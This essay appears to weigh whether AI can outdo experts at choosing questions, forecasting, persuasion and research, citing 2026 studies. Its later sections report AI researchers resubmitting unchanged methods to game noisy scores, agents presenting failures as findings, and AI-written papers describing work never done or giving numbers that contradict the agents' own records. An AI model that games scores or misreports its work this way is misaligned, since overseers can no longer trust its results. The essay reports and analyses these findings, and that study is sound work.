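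A machine might get around this by learning from the results of its questions. Si and colleagues suggest using the results of experiments as rewards for a system that proposes ideas. This is practical in machine learning, where a program can often test an idea within hours. Yang reports that AI can already search more designs for learning algorithms than researchers could by hand, though someone still has to decide what a good algorithm should achieve. In physics, the reward may take decades to arrive, as the explanation of Kamerlingh Onnes's result did.

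So the argument from human life doesn't show that machines can't learn to pose great questions, but it does show what they would have to learn from. There is currently plenty of evidence about which questions people soon find useful, but very little about which ones change a field.

### What mathematicians expect to keep

Mathematicians have had to consider sooner than most whether AI can pose the questions, because it now solves many of the problems they choose. Terence Tao told Live Science in 2025 that AI would soon sweep through thousands of conjectures and solve a few high-profile ones. That would still depend on people to pose the conjectures. Other mathematicians in the same article speculated that AI might one day invent new fields and tackle problems that nobody has considered.

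In his talk at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, reported in The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, Tao described a future with more proofs than people can absorb. Mathematicians would then have to decide which results matter, how to present them and what goals to pursue. Human researchers played a similar role after an AI disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture. Within a week, they had adapted its main technique to disprove another major conjecture.

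Tao's point is mostly about who should set the goals of mathematics. A community can keep the right to set its own goals even if a machine would choose better ones, much as a city can choose its own buildings without being the best architect. His view therefore gives no reason to expect that AI won't surpass mathematicians at choosing problems.

In an essay that The Decoder describes, the mathematician Kirwin Hampshire argues that his colleagues are fooling themselves if they think people can go on judging and enjoying mathematics after machines take over the proving. For him, the point of mathematics is to create it. He may be right about what mathematicians would lose, but that has no bearing on whether machines can choose problems.

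Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, raises a more practical worry. GPT-5.6 Pro twice solved, at the first attempt, a problem on which he had spent considerable time. He fears that if fewer people spend years acquiring deep expertise, no human community will understand the growing literature. Mathematicians learn which problems are promising largely by working on them and getting stuck. If they stop doing that, they may gradually become worse at choosing questions, even if the choice remains theirs, and AI could then surpass them at it without improving.

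## Fields where answers are hard to check

Within days of the announcement that a mathematician and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, argued on X that AI would probably soon outperform the best humans in nearly every field. Raj (2026) quotes much of the argument in *Superintelligence is arriving*. Wang thinks the Riemann hypothesis may be the most intellectually demanding problem ever devised. Since a machine has helped to solve it, he concludes that a lack of intelligence no longer holds machines back in other fields. He says the remaining gaps are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". By plumbing, he seems to mean connecting a model to the tools and data a job requires.

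Wang cites OpenAI's o3 as a precedent for this. In December 2024, it began to solve the hardest problems in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for school students. He thinks those problems take more raw intellect than most engineers or business people need at work, yet o3 could not do their jobs. Developers spent the next two years supplying the missing knowledge and tools, and models became good at programming and cybersecurity. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*, he wrote that "lack of raw intelligence was not the bottleneck" during those two years. He expects research to follow the same pattern. Business Today reports that he considers the hardest problems in nearly every academic field easier than the Riemann hypothesis, and that he thinks many physicists would call the atomic bomb "a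 homework problem" by comparison.

The argument has a hidden step. Let h(t) be the difficulty of a task t for people and m(t) its difficulty for machines. Wang needs it to be true that, for any two tasks s and t,

h(s) > h(t) implies m(s) > m(t).

If the order of difficulty is different for machines and people, a machine could solve the problem that people find hardest and still fail at many that they find easier. For most of the history of computing, the two orders were very different. Multiplying two 50-digit numbers is hard for a person and trivial for a machine, while picking out a cup on a cluttered table was hard for machines and easy for people. Language models learn from people, so their order is probably closer to ours, but still not the same. In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 scored 30% on the ARC-AGI-3 games, which ordinary people can solve, and a few weeks later another Claude model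 improved a famous bound in number theory.

Wang's precedent also comes from fields where results are easy to check, such as whether a program passes its tests or an intruder gets into a computer. Developers could therefore train models on these tasks by reinforcement learning, and the rapid progress after 2024 doesn't show that the same would happen in fields without such a test. Wang's use of the word "intelligence" is also a problem. If a model proves great theorems but makes a poor historian, he can call whatever it lacks "know-how", so no failure could count against his argument.

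### What a missing checker costs

Suppose a health ministry asks an AI system for a ten-year plan for dementia research. The system can write a thousand plans in a day, but the ministry can find out whether a plan is good only by carrying it out.

This makes the system hard to train. Luck also affects the results, so one outcome is weak evidence of a plan's quality. If 30% of good plans and 20% of mediocre ones lead to a useful treatment, the ministry would have to complete about 290 plans of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. At ten plans a year, all 580 would take 58 years. A model that writes proofs in Lean can make 580 attempts in an afternoon and have each one reliably checked.

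The ministry could ask experts or another AI system to score the plans on paper, and use the scores as the reward. But training would then favour the qualities the judges like, which only partly overlap with the qualities that make a plan work. When researchers carried out AI-generated research ideas that reviewers had preferred on paper, reviewers no longer rated them higher.

When answers are hard to check, it is also hard to tell how good a finished system is. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe this danger in research on making AI systems behave as intended, which they expect companies to hand over to AI. If the AI finds no solution, people will at least know that it has failed. It would be worse if the AI produced convincing work with an error that neither it nor the people checking it could spot, because everyone would then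 be confident and wrong. A dementia plan could also contain an error that no one spots.

The difficulty also affects anyone who wants to show that machines are still behind. If a system chose research plans better than any human, its plans might look much like those of a system that was merely good at writing plans, and it could take ten years to tell them apart. Evidence of superhuman judgment in such a field is therefore likely to be weak whether or not machines have it.

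### AlphaFold and fifty years of answers

AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, shows how a slow field can become checkable. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Since 1971 biologists have put their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which contained about 170,000 structures when DeepMind trained the version that made AlphaFold famous.

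During training, AlphaFold predicted a protein's shape from its sequence and those of related proteins in other species, and its internal numbers were adjusted according to how far the prediction was from the known structure. The related sequences help because two positions that tend to change together during evolution are often in contact. In 2020 the organisers of a regular contest collected structures that laboratories had worked out but not yet published, and asked teams to predict them. AlphaFold's typical error along the protein's backbone was about one ten-millionth of a millimetre, less than the width of an atom, and the next best team's was nearly three times as large. DeepMind has since published predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

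AlphaFold is clearly superhuman at predicting protein shapes, since nobody can work out a protein's shape from its sequence in their head. But it learned from an archive of protein structures that took half a century of experiments to build. If each structure had taken one scientist a year, the archive would represent 170,000 years of work. AlphaFold is also less reliable where the archive helps less, such as for proteins with few known relatives or for the effect of changing a single amino acid.

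The hypothetical ministry has nothing like this, because no archive contains 170,000 research plans with a reliable record of how well each turned out, and people can't build one quickly. AlphaFold therefore supports Wang's optimism in fields where people have already collected the answers or can run experiments cheaply enough to collect them soon.

### Forecasting

In forecasting, the answers come late, but they are usually clear. Until about 2025, the best human forecasters still beat AI systems on political and economic questions. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. Hundreds of entrants had given probabilities for events over about four months, such as an American state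 or EU country restricting the building of data centres. Jeffrey Liang built the winning system in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars.

The result is impressive, but it doesn't show that AI is better than the best forecasters, who may not enter the cup. With hundreds of entrants, the order at the top depends partly on luck. The scoring also rewards staying close to the truth for longer, which favours a program that can follow the news around the clock.

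The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI with people more directly in its test ForecastBench. As Epoch AI explains, participants estimate the probabilities of events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't be in a model's training data. Some questions come from prediction markets, and a program generates others from databases on subjects such as conflicts and share prices. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records of accurate prediction, set the human standard. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters could predict events 60 days away.

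In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The test could not detect a difference, but a small one in either direction may still exist. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving and answer new questions. The institute has to estimate how the same people would do on today's questions, and that estimate becomes less certain every month. The objection is sound, although Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions.

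Dominus (2026), writing under a pseudonym, found another weakness in ForecastBench. For the market questions, the test gives each entrant the current market price, and a program can do well by copying it. On 11 August the test had 527 entrants. Of those with enough settled market questions to judge, 442 had done worse than the price, and none had beaten it by more than chance could explain. If 500 entrants were all as good as the price, about 25 would still seem to beat it by the usual 5% standard. One AI system and the superforecasters' median forecast came closest to beating the price. So the parity on these questions is between two forecasters that add little or nothing to the market price.

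Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* judged in November that AI equals or beats the best humans on ordinary questions, such as whether a party will win an election. Conditional questions, such as how a victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash, are more useful for decisions. AI systems did significantly worse on those about a year earlier, and the experts consulted thought AI was still behind top superforecasters. Conditional questions are also much harder to check. If the party loses, nobody learns what the market would have done had it won, so the forecast can't be scored.

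How far a forecaster can outperform others depends on how much of the outcome is chance. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* uses the same squared-error penalty as the biased coin example. On Metaculus, professional forecasters improve on the naive guess by 0.13. If the naive guess is 50%, which has a penalty of 0.25, their average penalty is about 0.12. Even a system that knew the future could therefore improve on them by at most about 0.12, and some unknown part of that is pure chance.

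Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events. The prediction has survived so far, since AI merely matching humans would not contradict it and nobody has tested the best systems against strong human teams on fresh questions. But it looks much less likely to hold than it did a year ago, and it will fail if AI systems keep taking the top places against better opponents.

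How AI caught up may matter as much as the scores. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), a forecaster writes that these systems generally have worse judgment than people, though he works with a company that builds them. Their advantage is thoroughness, and in half an hour one can do research that would take him a week. For one question, a system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board, and for another it checked Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. He once thought that forecasting depended heavily on judgment, but now suspects that people often use judgment because they have no time for analysis. If that is true of other fields, machines could outthink people there without first acquiring good judgment.

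### Persuasion

Researchers can measure whether an argument changes someone's mind, even though arguments have no official score. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI system for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

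| Human persuaders | Average shift they caused, in points | Lead of the AI systems, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them had about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Coaching reduced the AI's lead from 6.0 points, measured within the first experiment alone, to 4.1. Across the first two experiments, none of the 275 human persuaders was clearly better than the AI systems.

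Speed and volume seem to explain the lead. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI systems wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters. Its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the number of claims a speaker made predicted how persuasive they were. In Bostrom's terms, this is closer to speed superintelligence than to quality superintelligence, at a single task, since there is no sign that the AI found better arguments than a champion could.

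The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with an unrelated chat, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again, after a median of ten months for the opinion experiments, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was by then too small to detect, as was any effect on a new donation. The experiments also tested only written conversations with strangers. A friend, or someone speaking in person, might be more persuasive than a debater typing under time pressure.

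Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was only about persuading people to act against their own interests, and giving a few pence to a charity they approve of is hardly against their interests. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore haven't refuted it, but they have refuted the broader idea that trained people are already so close to the limit of written persuasion that a machine can't clearly beat them.

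The experiments also show that people can be poor checkers. Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and their sense of whether a speaker had lied had almost no relation to the share of the speaker's claims that were false. If developers trained a system to write research plans that convince experts, it might learn to do so with a flood of plausible claims. Experts would resist this better than members of the public, but nobody has shown that they would resist it well enough.

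### AI research with and without a score

Two studies from the summer of 2026 gave Claude Opus 4.8 work in AI research and got very different results. A program could score the work in only one of the studies.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme, tested Claude on scored tasks. The tasks were to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, such as deception or telling users what they want to hear. Five copies of Claude worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each copy proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one processor, received a score from a separate program, and shared the result with the others.

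For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten problems, with up to eight hours for each. The best AI method beat the best human one on all seven problems, and the AI systems took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. Giving the AI systems a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct contest, because the people could not test and improve their ideas. The AI score is also the best of roughly 150, which inflates it. If all 150 methods were equally good and random error typically moved a score by two points, the best score would be about five points too high. A few of the AI researchers tried to exploit this by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Chen and colleagues add that their results may not carry over to open-ended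 research that is hard to supervise.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an AI agent worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personalities that language models can adopt and one about detecting when a model's data have changed. For each question, the agent had six days and 3,000 dollars to spend on the model, plus additional money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would submissions to a leading conference. They gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

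The agents did all the engineering without help, which had surprised most of the researchers' colleagues, and their first hypotheses resembled those of the original authors. But they made poor decisions about what to do next. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests and then presented the failures as findings. An AI referee reviewed their drafts over about 15 rounds, never accepted one, and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

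Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that a machine had written the submissions, and they had their own way of answering the questions. Kapoor and Narayanan, who co-wrote the study, had also argued in print that AI's effects will arrive slowly. But a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in much the same ways, and both reviewers were confident in their verdicts.

The problem persists in newer models. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, most connected with American national laboratories, for 15 research directions that nobody had published and for what a successful paper on each would have to show. Nine AI agents each wrote one paper per direction, and none of the 135 papers met all the conditions. Of these, 114 failed an honesty check, most often because they described work the agent had not done or gave numbers that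 contradicted the agent's own records. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 11 of its 15 papers passing this check.

That test is strict because a paper fails if it misses a single condition. If a paper had 40 conditions to meet and a 95% chance of meeting each, it would meet them all only about 13% of the time. The marker was also an AI system, GPT-6 Astra itself, though the scientists had reviewed and edited its list of conditions. The result is therefore better evidence that agents still produce untrustworthy papers than of how far they are from producing good ones.

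The contrast between the first two studies doesn't isolate the effect of a score. Chen and colleagues let their AI researchers make many attempts and compared them with people who had at most a day, whereas Kirgis and colleagues compared a single project with months of human work. Still, the most natural explanation is that the successful agents could use a score to see when an idea had failed, while the others had to judge that for themselves. Wang might call this skill know-how, but knowing when a question is settled or when to abandon an approach is a large part of what people mean by good scientific judgment. The agents without a score lacked it in the field their makers know best, which Wang describes as much less demanding than the Riemann hypothesis.

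This gap may close. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reliable judge of research could drive quick progress through reinforcement learning. The AI referee agreed with the human experts, so it might already be such a judge. But both papers were bad, and a referee that rejects everything would also have agreed with the experts. To find out, researchers would need to give it good papers too.

### Waiting for experiments

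The last item on Wang's list, experimentation, would remain even if machines had perfect judgment. Suppose a project takes n rounds, and each round consists of a period of thinking, t, followed by an experiment of length e. The whole project takes

T = n(t + e).

A plant breeder might spend three months thinking and then nine months growing a trial crop. The table shows what happens when a machine takes over the thinking.

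| Who plans the trials | Rounds | Thinking per round | Experiment per round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The breeder | 10 | 3 months | 9 months | 10 years |
| A machine that thinks instantly | 10 | 0 | 9 months | 7.5 years |
| A machine that also needs half as many trials | 5 | 0 | 9 months | 3 years 9 months |
| A machine that needs only one trial | 1 | 0 | 9 months | 9 months |

Infinitely fast thinking alone saves only a quarter of the time. Choosing better trials saves more, but that saving is also limited. If 1,000 explanations are equally likely and each trial has only two possible results, k trials can distinguish at most 2^k explanations. Nine trials can distinguish at most 512 and ten at most 1,024, so no plan can guarantee the answer in fewer than ten. Testing the explanations one at a time would take about 500 trials on average. Good thinking can therefore save about 490 trials,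 but at nine months each, the remaining ten still take seven and a half years.

Researchers can shorten the wait in several ways. With enough land, they could test all 1,000 explanations in a single season, though money would then be the constraint. An instrument that returns thousands of measurements can rule out far more than half of the explanations at once. Earlier results can also reduce the number of trials needed by making some explanations much more likely than others. AlphaFold is the extreme case, in which old experiments replace most new ones. These methods work less well when the process under study is slow. A trial of a treatment meant to prevent dementia over 20 years takes a long time unless researchers find an early sign that reliably predicts the outcome.

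Predicting the results of experiments before running them would save more trials. Chen and colleagues suggest training models to do this because their method depends on quick tests. Their AI researchers could try hundreds of ideas in 30-minute trials, but some failures may appear only after an AI system has worked for days. The language models' success on BrainBench suggests that such predictions are possible, though they are least reliable for the experiments most worth running.

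Slow experiments hold people back too, so a machine that needs five trials where the breeder needs ten is still the better scientist. But the wait makes it less likely that AI will soon move faster than people can follow in such fields, because people can read and think while the crops grow. The wait also delays proof that the machine is better, since finishing one project in five trials might be luck, and ruling that out would take many more projects, each lasting years.
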